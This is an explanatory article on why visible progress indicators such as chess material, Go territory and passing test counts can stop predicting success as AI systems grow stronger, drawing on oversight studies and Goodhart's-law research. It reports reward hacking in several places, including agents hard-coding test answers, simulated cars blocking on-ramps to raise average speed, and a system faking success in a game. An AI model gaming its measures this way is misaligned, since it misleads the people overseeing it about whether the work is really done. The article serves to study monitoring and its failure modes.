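# Visible signs of progress that stop tracking success as AI systems get stronger

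## What progress indicators are and why monitors use them

A progress indicator is a quantity that a person uses during a task to judge how likely the task is to succeed. Chess players count pieces, Go players estimate territory, and programmers check how many automated tests a program passes. People rely on these indicators because they have to decide whether to stop a long task, correct it or leave it alone before they know its outcome. If an AI system does the task better than the person monitoring it could, that person may have little other evidence of how well it is going.

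The outcome is what the person watching ultimately cares about, such as a won game or software that meets its specification (the written description of what the software should do). The optimizer is the player, program or agent whose progress someone is watching, and it can be a human, such as a chess master. The monitor is the person or program that watches the optimizer and can stop or correct it. An indicator is legible if a person can read it without help from a stronger machine. A chess engine's evaluation of a position may predict the result very well, but it is not legible because a person can check it only by consulting another engine.

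### Why monitors depend on signs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task. The overseer looks for cues, weighs them, and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough. This works only if the cues are available in time and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. A count of passing tests is readily available and hard to overlook, but the overseer may misinterpret it because a given value may no longer mean what it used to. As Gaube and colleagues also note, the time between a cue and a possible failure limits what an overseer can do, so an accurate cue that arrives late can be useless for control.

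Most of what researchers know about how people watch AI systems at work comes from software development, where coding agents (programs built on language models that write code, run commands and revise their own work) have become common. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using agents on their own projects. While an agent ran, the developers alternated between monitoring it, by reading its reasoning, commands and file changes, and waiting, when they did other work or watched YouTube. Afterwards they reviewed the result. One developer first checked how many of the agreed tests passed, and tried the feature by hand only once they did. The researchers also analysed online discussions, where one developer described having agents run for days without interruption.

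*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 57% reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. When reviewing agents' code, 63% compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected the changes directly, and only 38% relied on automated tests.

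*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, who rarely watched agents in real time. When they did look for trouble, they used indirect cues, such as an unusually long run. Several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and one said that test results were easier to review than the code itself. Another thought developers could stop looking at the code altogether, provided that people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured exactly what the designer wanted, which is a lot to require. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the 17 worked at the same large technology company and most delegated fairly small tasks, which leaves less to watch.

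Usage records fit somewhere between the two accounts. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users of the agent Claude Code pushed back or interrupted it on about half of their prompts. They pushed back after 46% of prompts and interrupted on only 3.5% to 5.2%. People therefore correct agents often but seldom stop them mid-run, which makes whatever they glance at during the run, or at its end, more important.

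### Pieces, territory and tests

A chess player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. The best-known way to measure progress during a game gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has no point value because losing it ends the game. The indicator is the difference between the two sides' totals, so a player with an extra rook is "five points up".

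These values are not part of the rules of chess. They are averages over quiet positions, and strong players have long known their limits. Trading a bishop and knight for a rook and pawn is even by the count, six points for six, but in the middle of the game the bishop and knight are usually worth more. In a 1969 game between Reshko and Faibisovich, Black had an extra queen and still stood worse, because the queen had nothing to attack while White's pieces were closing in on the black king. Chess players call this kind of advantage compensation, meaning a less visible advantage gained in return for giving up something visible. The averages still hold up well. Estimates from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, put the knight at 3.05 pawns, the bishop at 3.33, the rook at 5.63 and the queen at 9.5, close to the values taught in the 18th century. An odds game, in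 which one side starts without one or more pieces, lets an experimenter set the count in advance.

It is harder to tell who is winning in Go, although the scoring looks simpler. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19 by 19 grid. Territory is the empty points that only one player's stones surround. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is territory plus stones on the board; Japanese rules count somewhat differently but usually produce the same winner. White also receives a fixed bonus for moving second, called the komi, which is commonly 6.5 or 7.5 points. If Black finishes with 184 points and White with 177, Black has more of the board, but a komi of 7.5 raises White's score to 184.5, and White wins by half a point.

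In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by forty. The number of points by which a player wins or loses is the margin. Win probability, the estimated chance of winning from a given position, is therefore different from the expected margin. A player who is slightly ahead may sensibly give up ten points of territory to remove the one danger that could still lose the game. This looks like a mistake to a spectator who is counting territory. The spectator also has a difficulty that a chess spectator does not, because the borders are unsettled for much of the game and any count of territory is a forecast of who will end up with what.

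An automated test is a small piece of code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The progress indicator is the share of tests that pass. Visible tests are those the coding agent can run while it works. Held-out tests check the same program, but the agent never sees them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a database. The visible tests check separately whether the program can retrieve records, join two tables and group the results, while a held-out test makes one query that needs all of these at once. The specification already requires such combinations, so a program that genuinely implements it should pass both sets.

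Researchers use held-out tests as an imperfect stand-in for the outcome, since these tests also cover a finite number of cases. Most ordinary developers have only the visible tests, and there are good reasons to use them. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reviews work on long-running agents and concludes that grading by running the code is more reliable than the agent's own report of success. It also cites guidance from the AI company Anthropic to keep a list that marks each feature as passing or failing, so that a new session of the agent starts from facts.

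Tests can guide a large amount of unattended work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 in which 16 agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the environment, reasoning that a flawed test would lead the agents to solve the wrong problem. The compiler had a 99% pass rate on most standard test suites and could build the Linux operating system's kernel, but it failed to compile some other projects, produced slow code, and relied on an existing compiler for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini warned that when nobody is working alongside the agents, a passing test suite can easily be mistaken for finished work.

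### Skill is different from pressure on the indicator

Skill is how well the optimizer achieves the outcome. Pressure on the indicator is how strongly someone trains or selects the optimizer to raise the indicator itself. People often confuse the two because a "more optimized" system sounds like it has more of both.

Chess engines are highly skilled and under little pressure to collect pieces, because their developers keep a new version if it wins more games, regardless of how many pieces it captures. Many engines have, however, used piece values in the formula that evaluates positions, which built a preference for material into how they chose moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, is a clearer case because its objective was to win and did not include territory. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, argued that a visible lead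 could disappear from its play for this reason. Humans had associated gaining territory with trying to win, but he suggested that at AlphaGo's level of skill, maximizing the chance of winning was only weakly correlated with the extra territory a human could see. He offered this as a conjecture, and after AlphaGo lost a game he added that the loss had at least partly invalidated it.

Developers often train coding agents with passing tests as the reward. They may also run several attempts and keep the one that passes the most tests, or tell the agent to continue until every test passes. These practices all optimize for the indicator, which encourages reward hacking, meaning raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, an agent could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. This doesn't require much skill at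 building software, and more skill might even reduce the problem, since an agent that can build a working program has less need for the shortcut.

Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly wrote in 1976 that achievement tests can be good indicators of what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but lose that value once the scores become the goal of the teaching. Neither observation implies that a test becomes uninformative merely because the pupils are very good. Whether that also happens is a separate empirical question, and it is hard to settle with evidence from coding agents alone, because a newer model usually has both more skill and more training on tests. Games are useful here because players are not rewarded for pieces or territory.

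### How an indicator can fail

Decorrelation means that the statistical link between an indicator and the outcome weakens, disappears or reverses. Which of these has happened matters to a monitor. An indicator can also fail because it stops varying at all. Suppose a monitor oversees 100 runs of a coding agent, 60 of which will end in working software, and has time to step in on 50.

An indicator is saturated when nearly every run scores at the top, so it can no longer be used to tell runs apart. If all 100 runs show every test passing, the indicator's correlation with success is undefined, because the formula divides by the indicator's spread, which is zero. Saturation is at least easy to notice, and monitors can respond by measuring performance on harder tasks. After Carlini's agents reached a 99% pass rate, they moved on to compiling real open-source projects, where failures still occurred.

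Now suppose that 50 runs show 90% of tests passing and the other 50 show 60%, but 30 runs in each group will succeed. The indicator varies, but it gives no information about which runs will succeed. A monitor who steps in on the low-scoring half does no better than one who picks runs at random, and can't tell this from the screen.

The worst case for a monitor that trusts an indicator is when higher scores mean a lower chance of success. Suppose 20 of the high-scoring runs will succeed and 30 will fail, while 40 of the low-scoring runs will succeed. This could happen if agents that take shortcuts pass many tests early, while agents that build proper foundations pass few until late. A monitor that steps in on low scores would then disturb 40 sound runs and leave 30 bad ones alone. A reversal is also the easiest failure to fix if the monitor knows about it, because it can step in on high scores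 instead, whereas reversing an uninformative indicator doesn't help.

Formal work on Goodhart's law draws related distinctions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models pressure on a measure $M$ of a goal $G$ by considering only cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$ that rises without limit. In the weak form, $M$ and $G$ become uncorrelated. In the benign form, they also become uncorrelated, but $G$ keeps increasing. In the strong form, the expected goal $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m]$ falls as the threshold rises, so pushing the measure further does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a strong form in which the correlation turns negative.

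In the benign form, results can improve while the indicator becomes useless for deciding which run needs help. An improving track record therefore doesn't prove that the monitor can still tell which runs need help. Even an indicator that has worked well for a long time may fail, because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization and break once the optimization is strong enough.

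The evidence has to show three things: whether the link between a sign and success weakens as systems get stronger, why it weakens, and whether this harms a monitor who must act in time. The link could weaken because more skilled systems find less visible advantages, because pressure inflates the number, or because the scale has reached its limit. Timing matters because a territory count that agrees with the result on the last move of the game may be accurate but comes too late to inform a decision.

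## Theory: why an indicator can stop tracking success

At least five mechanisms can weaken the link between a progress indicator and the outcome, and a monitor should respond to them differently. In some cases the indicator matters as much as before and only the correlation has shrunk, while in others a high score is a warning. The correlation alone doesn't show which mechanism is responsible, but the mechanisms rest on different assumptions and predict different results when someone changes the indicator, the task or the training.

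### Too little variation

Grandmasters rarely lose a rook by accident, so their games stay nearly equal in material much longer than beginners' games. Because material differs so little, it can't explain much of the difference in results, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

Let $r$ be the correlation between indicator and outcome over the full range of cases, and let $u$ be the share of the indicator's original spread (its standard deviation) that remains. The new correlation is

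$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the outcome is scaled to have a variance of 1, the indicator accounts for $r^2$ of that variance and everything else accounts for $1 - r^2$. Multiplying the indicator's standard deviation by $u$ multiplies its part of the variance by $u^2$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The new correlation, $r'$, is the square root of the indicator's share of the new total variance. With $r = 0.8$ and $u = 0.2$, the correlation falls to about 0.26, and the indicator's share of the variance in outcomes falls from 64% to less than 7%.

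The formula assumes a linear relation, the same amount of scatter all along the line, and no change except in the indicator's range. Under those assumptions, an extra pawn improves the expected result by as much as it did before. The correlation should therefore return if someone widens the range again, by removing a piece before the game or by setting harder tasks.

A developer who runs many attempts and keeps only the best-scoring ones also removes most of the variation in the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the goal and the errors in the measure both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the correlation between score and goal among the top scores falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the correlation starts at 0.8, it is about 0.38 among the top 1% of runs and still about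 0.29 among the top one in 10,000. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that if the errors depend closely enough on the goal, the correlation among the top scores can stay arbitrarily close to 1.

### Giving up something visible for something hidden

Suppose a chess player keeps getting chances to sacrifice a pawn. One time in ten, the sacrifice gains a hidden advantage worth 1.5 pawns, and otherwise it gains nothing. A player who takes every chance loses 0.85 of a pawn on average per sacrifice, because the average gain is only 0.15. A player who makes only the good sacrifices gains half a pawn each time. A spectator who counts pieces sees both players lose one pawn per sacrifice.

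For players in between, being a pawn down can be a good or a bad sign. Out of 100 offers, accepting the 10 good ones gains a net 5 pawns in total, and accepting any of the 90 bad ones loses a pawn. A player who accepts all the good offers therefore breaks even by also accepting 5 bad ones, or one in 18. If the player accepts fewer bad offers than that, being a pawn down is on average a good sign.

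This happens only if hidden advantages exist, the player can recognize them, and the player chose most of the deficits. A strong player who blunders a pawn gets nothing in return for it. The correlation should therefore weaken or reverse for voluntary deficits but persist for imposed ones. Games at rook odds are a useful test because the experimenter removes the rook, so the player can't trade it for an advantage.

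Economists call a similar problem Milton Friedman's thermostat, after his 2003 Wall Street Journal article *The Fed's Thermostat*, which compared the US central bank to a thermostat. A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days, which keeps the house at the same temperature. Fuel use would therefore show no correlation with room temperature, even though the furnace keeps the house warm.

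The economist Nick Rowe, quoted in The American Prospect, retold this with a car. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver trying to hold a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal moves and the slope changes, but the speed stays almost constant, so the passenger could conclude that neither affects it. Suppose speed varies with $g - h$, where $g$ is the push from the pedal and $h$ is the drag from the hill. If the driver offsets every hill exactly, $g = h$ and the speed is constant. If the driver offsets only 80% of each hill, $g - h = -0.2h$, so the car slows a little on hills even as the driver presses the pedal harder. The passenger then finds a negative correlation between the pedal and the speed, though pressing the pedal still makes the car go faster than it otherwise would.

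If a chess player is like a driver trying to hold a steady speed over hills, material is the pedal, the hidden features of the position are the hills, and the chance of winning is the speed. A strong player gives up material when the position offers enough in return, so the correlation between material and results depends on how the player makes decisions as well as on how much material helps. *A hand on the thermostat* argues similarly that the better a central bank does its job, the weaker the correlation between economic conditions and inflation should be. It also quotes Rowe's suggestion that inflation targeting, by holding inflation steady, destroyed the signal that central banks were meant to respond to.

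The thermostat example shows that a missing correlation is compatible with excellent control, but the missing correlation isn't evidence of that control. A passenger would see no correlation between pedal and speed if a skilled driver were holding a steady speed over hills, but also if the pedal had come loose. To tell the two apart, the passenger has to know about the hills or press the pedal and see what happens. Assuming that a struggling system must be compensating is therefore not a good enough reason to leave it alone.

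### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose the score $S$ is the true value $V$ plus an independent error $X$ with a mean of zero. Let both be normal, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, and let $\mu$ be the mean of $V$. For normal variables, the expected true value is a straight-line function of the score, with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(V,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Because the error is independent of the true value, the covariance is just $\sigma_V^2$, and the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. Hence

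$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

If the two variances are equal, a run that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average, so someone who takes the score at face value will tend to overestimate the run. But the slope is always positive, so a higher score still predicts a better run, however high the score goes.

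That reassurance depends on the errors being normal or similarly well behaved. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens for several shapes of error:

| Errors and goal | Correlation among the top scores | True value among the top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, normal goal | Fades very slowly to zero | Keeps rising |
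| Exponential errors, bounded goal | Exactly zero past a threshold | Levels off |
| Power-law errors, bounded goal | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power-law errors, goal with an even heavier tail | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |

The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. If an error is known to exceed some level, the expected overshoot is proportional to that level. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, a run needs a score of at least 4 to be selected, and the expected overshoot is two-thirds of the error needed. A worthless run needs an error of at least 4, so the worthless runs that are selected score about 6.7 on average. A perfect run needs an error of only 3, so the perfect runs that are selected score 6 on average. The worst of the selected runs therefore have the highest average scores.

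An indicator can correlate strongly with success overall and still lead to a poor result when it is maximized. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers had underestimated how habit-forming its content was. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. The best setting for users scored 56,539 on satisfaction, while the setting that scored highest on the designers' measure scored 986 on satisfaction. The damage can be greater when the indicator's errors depend on the goal. In one case from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, large errors are most likely when the goal's value is low, and selecting for high scores drives that value to its minimum.

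Whether real measures have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines reward models, which are programs trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers use their scores to train language models. The paper proves that if the errors are independent of the true value and heavier-tailed than it, selecting for ever higher scores eventually leaves the true value no better than average. The researchers then sampled the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for texts with extremely high scores found none that would make the problem serious. This evidence is indirect, because they could observe only the scores, not the errors. They also thought that the errors are probably not independent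 of the true value in practice.

### What happens when reward models are pushed too far

Reward models also provide the best measurements of how optimization pressure affects an indicator. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human preferences, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimized language models to score well on the smaller reward models, using reinforcement learning (training the language model to earn higher scores) and best-of-$n$ sampling (generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score).

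Under both methods the score from the small model kept climbing, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. The researchers measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

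where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still held.

The derivation above shows that normal noise can't produce a fall, so something else must have contributed. Gao and colleagues discuss possible causes using four variants of Goodhart's law distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart is the selection for noise described above. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches unfamiliar cases where the old relation no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better only up to a point, and a reward model trained only on answers below that point will keep rewarding length beyond it. Causal Goodhart occurs when the indicator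 and the outcome share a cause. Padding an answer, for instance, doesn't make it informative, even though informative answers tend to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, the optimizer actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal kind and thought their models were too weak for the adversarial kind.

They compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between the optimized score and the true score was almost the same. They tried only two sizes, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the damage came from how hard they optimized the score, not from how capable the model was.

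Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely push given the amount of data behind the measure. They proved that, in a simplified model, the true gain is at most

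$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true values among possible answers, $K$ the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where $K$ equals the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling, and it risks making the answers worse.

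More data helps, but slowly. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human preferences. The formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the best true score reached by their smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fitted those scores almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

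### An objective that ignores the indicator

A Go program trained only to win ignores the margin of victory. Suppose it can choose between a quiet move that wins 99% of the time, usually by 2 points, and an ambitious one that wins 95% of the time, usually by 20. It plays the quiet move, and a spectator sees its lead shrink as the win becomes safer. If several moves offer the same chance of winning, the program may play any of them, so the margin can rise or fall. Unlike a sacrifice in chess, giving up this territory need not bring any advantage in return.

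The size of a lead may track success less well as Go players get stronger. A weak player will make mistakes later in the game, so extra territory improves their chances of winning by giving them a lead large enough to absorb those mistakes. A player who can reliably defend a half-point lead doesn't need the extra territory.

The argument depends on three assumptions: a large win is worth no more than a narrow one, the safest move often isn't the one that gains the most territory, and the program is usually ahead. When the program is behind, it should take risks that make it lose by more if they fail, so the margin may make a game look closer or more one-sided than it was. If the explanation is right, rewarding the program for its margin should make territory informative again. This can be checked with Go programs such as KataGo, whose objective includes the score.

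Yudkowsky, who proposed this explanation for AlphaGo's games, also thought the human opponent contributed. He suspected that Lee Sedol was giving up chances to win that he couldn't see while keeping the territory he could see, which would make a lopsided game look even. He thought this was an accident of how Go works. AlphaGo was unlikely to be hiding its strength, since it had trained against itself and probably had no concept of a human opponent. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that the games might have looked close because of a quirk in its search method.

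### Gaming the indicator

The remaining mechanism is reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built them, including one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. Researchers have proposed two formal definitions of when reward hacking is possible.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, meaning the reward that the system actually receives. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals of the two rewards under policy $\pi$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

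$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true reward. If it counts only the attic, it can. Cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 point to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. Small errors in the weights can matter too. A proxy that values all three rooms equally is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it favours cleaning the other two rooms over cleaning the kitchen alone, which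 is worth more.

Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can vary its behaviour continuously, for example by slightly changing the probability of each action, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each situation, so unless the two rewards point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition missing from the original theorem, and finds no similar guarantee when the flaw is in a simulation of the world instead of the reward. This matters to anyone who judges an agent by its behaviour in simulation.

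Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A pair counts as hackable even if no realistic training process would find the policies that make it so. Almost every progress indicator is therefore hackable in this sense, including many that work well.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how people choose indicators. They call a proxy "correlated" if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

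In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimized cars learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps stayed stuck. The true reward was about 25 times as bad as under human-like driving. The same thing happened, less dramatically, in the study's other four environments, which included insulin dosing and a language model trained on a reward model.

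They also proved how far the original correlation can be trusted. If gains in both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \ \geq\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy. Take $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 4$. The square root then comes to 1.2, so a proxy gain of 1.6 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A proxy gain of 1 guarantees nothing. A correlation that a monitor has observed in ordinary runs is therefore good evidence only while the system behaves roughly as it did in those runs.

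If an indicator is being gamed, it should diverge from similar measures that nobody optimized. For coding agents, this would be a gap between scores on visible and held-out tests, which SpecBench measures. If the indicator is low because of compensation or indifference, there may be no such gap.

### When a weaker observer thinks a stronger player has erred

Yudkowsky argued that when an indicator looks bad but the system is known to be very strong, the monitor should believe the system. If a spectator thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, the spectator should conclude that X was worse than it looked or that Y was better. He compared this with share prices, which are often wrong in hindsight, though an ordinary investor can't say in advance in which direction. Similarly, AlphaGo doesn't play perfectly, but a human can't tell which of its moves are mistakes.

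An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a spectator objects to 90% of real mistakes and also to 5% of good moves, because they look odd. If the player makes mistakes on 20% of moves, 82% of the objections are correct. If the player makes mistakes on 1% of moves, only 15% of the objections are correct. The spectator is equally perceptive in both cases, but the stronger player makes so few mistakes that most objections are false alarms. According to an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, some observers of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol first thought that move 37 of the second game, which became the most famous move of the match, was an error by the person placing the stones.

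The argument holds only if the player is about equally strong in every kind of position. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after some strange moves, and Yudkowsky concluded that it was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing many moves that looked stupid because they were too clever and a few that really were stupid. If the program errs 30% of the time in some recognizable kind of position, 89% of the same spectator's objections there will be correct. Yudkowsky used the name "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a program is partly superhuman but a person can still understand and exploit its flaws, and he admitted that the window might be wider than he had thought. He maintained that chess programs had left this stage years earlier and that the argument applies to them unchanged.

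The player must also be pursuing the outcome that the observer cares about. An agent trained to pass tests may be extremely good at passing them, but if it hard-codes the answers, a programmer is right to object to the software, even if the agent made no mistake by the standard it was trained on. Observers may also know something the system doesn't. A chess program has the complete rules and the whole board, while a coding agent has a written specification that may leave out much of what the customer wants.

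Even where all of this holds, the argument only covers whether a move was the best one available, not who is winning. An engine that starts without a rook can find the best move every time and still lose, so a spectator who thinks it is losing because it is a rook down isn't claiming that it made a mistake.

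## Match records from Go: territory, margin and win probability

AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 9 March 2016, was an accidental test of monitoring, because the public saw only the board while DeepMind also had the program's own estimate of its chances. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) describes the game from the room where DeepMind's leaders were sitting. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, whispered "It's looking good." Later, about three hours into the game, chief executive Demis Hassabis passed his phone to other Google executives, who smiled. Their confidence came from engineers who were following AlphaGo's evaluation of the position.

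The experts commentating for the public were unsure who was winning until just before the end. Michael Redmond, an American professional with the top rank of 9 dan, said late in the game that it was still "very close". Hassabis frowned and shook his head, and Lee resigned soon afterwards. Google's recap, quoted in GBH's *A.I. Program From Google Beats Human World Champ In Game Of Go* (2016), nevertheless described the players as "neck-and-neck" throughout the game.

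We can't tell from the game whether Redmond misjudged the board, or by how much. According to the game records in *Learning to Play* (2026), all five games of the match ended in resignation, so nobody counted a final score. Lee said afterwards that an early mistake had burdened him for the rest of the game, so he may have noticed trouble that the commentators missed. But Redmond and Hassabis may both have been right, because a game can be very close in points when its result is almost certain.

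### What one point is worth

Modern Go programs can report both a win probability and an expected final margin. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) compares the two and gives an example in which losing one point lowers the win probability by 50 percentage points late in the game but by only 5 early on. Early in a game, most of the board is open and either player may still gain or lose dozens of points, so a single point rarely decides the result. Near the end, only a few points may be left to fight over, and one of them can decide the game.

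A formula from Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, makes this easier to see. SAI is a Go program built on Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor. If $m$ is the expected margin after komi, SAI estimates the chance of winning as

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta m}}$$

where $\beta$ is larger the more settled the game is. Suppose a mistake turns a half-point lead into a half-point deficit. With $\beta = 0.2$, the chance of winning falls from 52.5% to 47.5%. With $\beta = 2.2$, it falls from 75% to 25%. These values of $\beta$ reproduce Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's example, and they also show what a small lead can mean. A player who is two points ahead has a 60% chance of winning in the open position and a 99% chance in the settled one.

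Someone who counts territory also has to know how much of the board is undecided. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that the expected margin can stay close to even for a whole game while the win probability drifts towards 0 or 100%. A commentator who reports only the margin will make such a game sound open long after it has been decided.

The margin can also give an earlier warning than the win probability. In a game where Black starts with a large handicap, Black's lead may shrink steadily while Black's win probability stays above 90%, then collapses when the lead disappears. Someone who had watched only the win probability might think the last small mistake was special, when it was one of many. In this case, the shrinking lead is the better sign for a monitor who wants time to step in, even though the win probability is more closely tied to the outcome.

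### Were the games ever even?

Some professionals who reviewed games 1 and 2 thought that Lee had been doing well and that the games later turned in AlphaGo's favour. Yudkowsky suspected that there was no turn, and that Lee's chances declined slowly from one slightly imperfect move to the next. This fitted his conjecture that visible territory was only weakly related to the chance of winning. He suggested that AlphaGo might have won even if it had given Lee a one-stone handicap. He expected stronger programs to settle this within a few years. After AlphaGo lost game 4, he added that nobody yet knew whether truly superhuman play would also look even until the end.

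DeepMind later published commentaries on all five games that include AlphaGo's assessments during play (American Go E-Journal, 2016). DeepMind's *Challenge Match* gives AlphaGo's win probability as 56% after move 26 of game 5. AlphaGo produced these figures itself, so they can't confirm that its judgement was right. Later researchers ran KataGo, a much stronger program, on game 2, but for other purposes. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen measured how often KataGo's search kept the move its neural network first proposed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used the game to illustrate a measure of how strongly fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. Neither analysis shows who was ahead in game 1, or when.

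Cerioli and colleagues help explain why counting may be hard. Their measure of "strategic tension" is high when a single move can change who is likely to own several separate areas, so that an observer can't assess each area on its own. Among human players, tension falls as rank rises, because strong players settle their positions more efficiently than beginners. But professionals have played with more tension since 2016 than before, and tournament games between different AI programs have even more. So greater skill doesn't necessarily make a board harder to read, but the style of play that programs introduced may. The rise among professionals began around 2008, too early for AlphaGo to have been its only cause.

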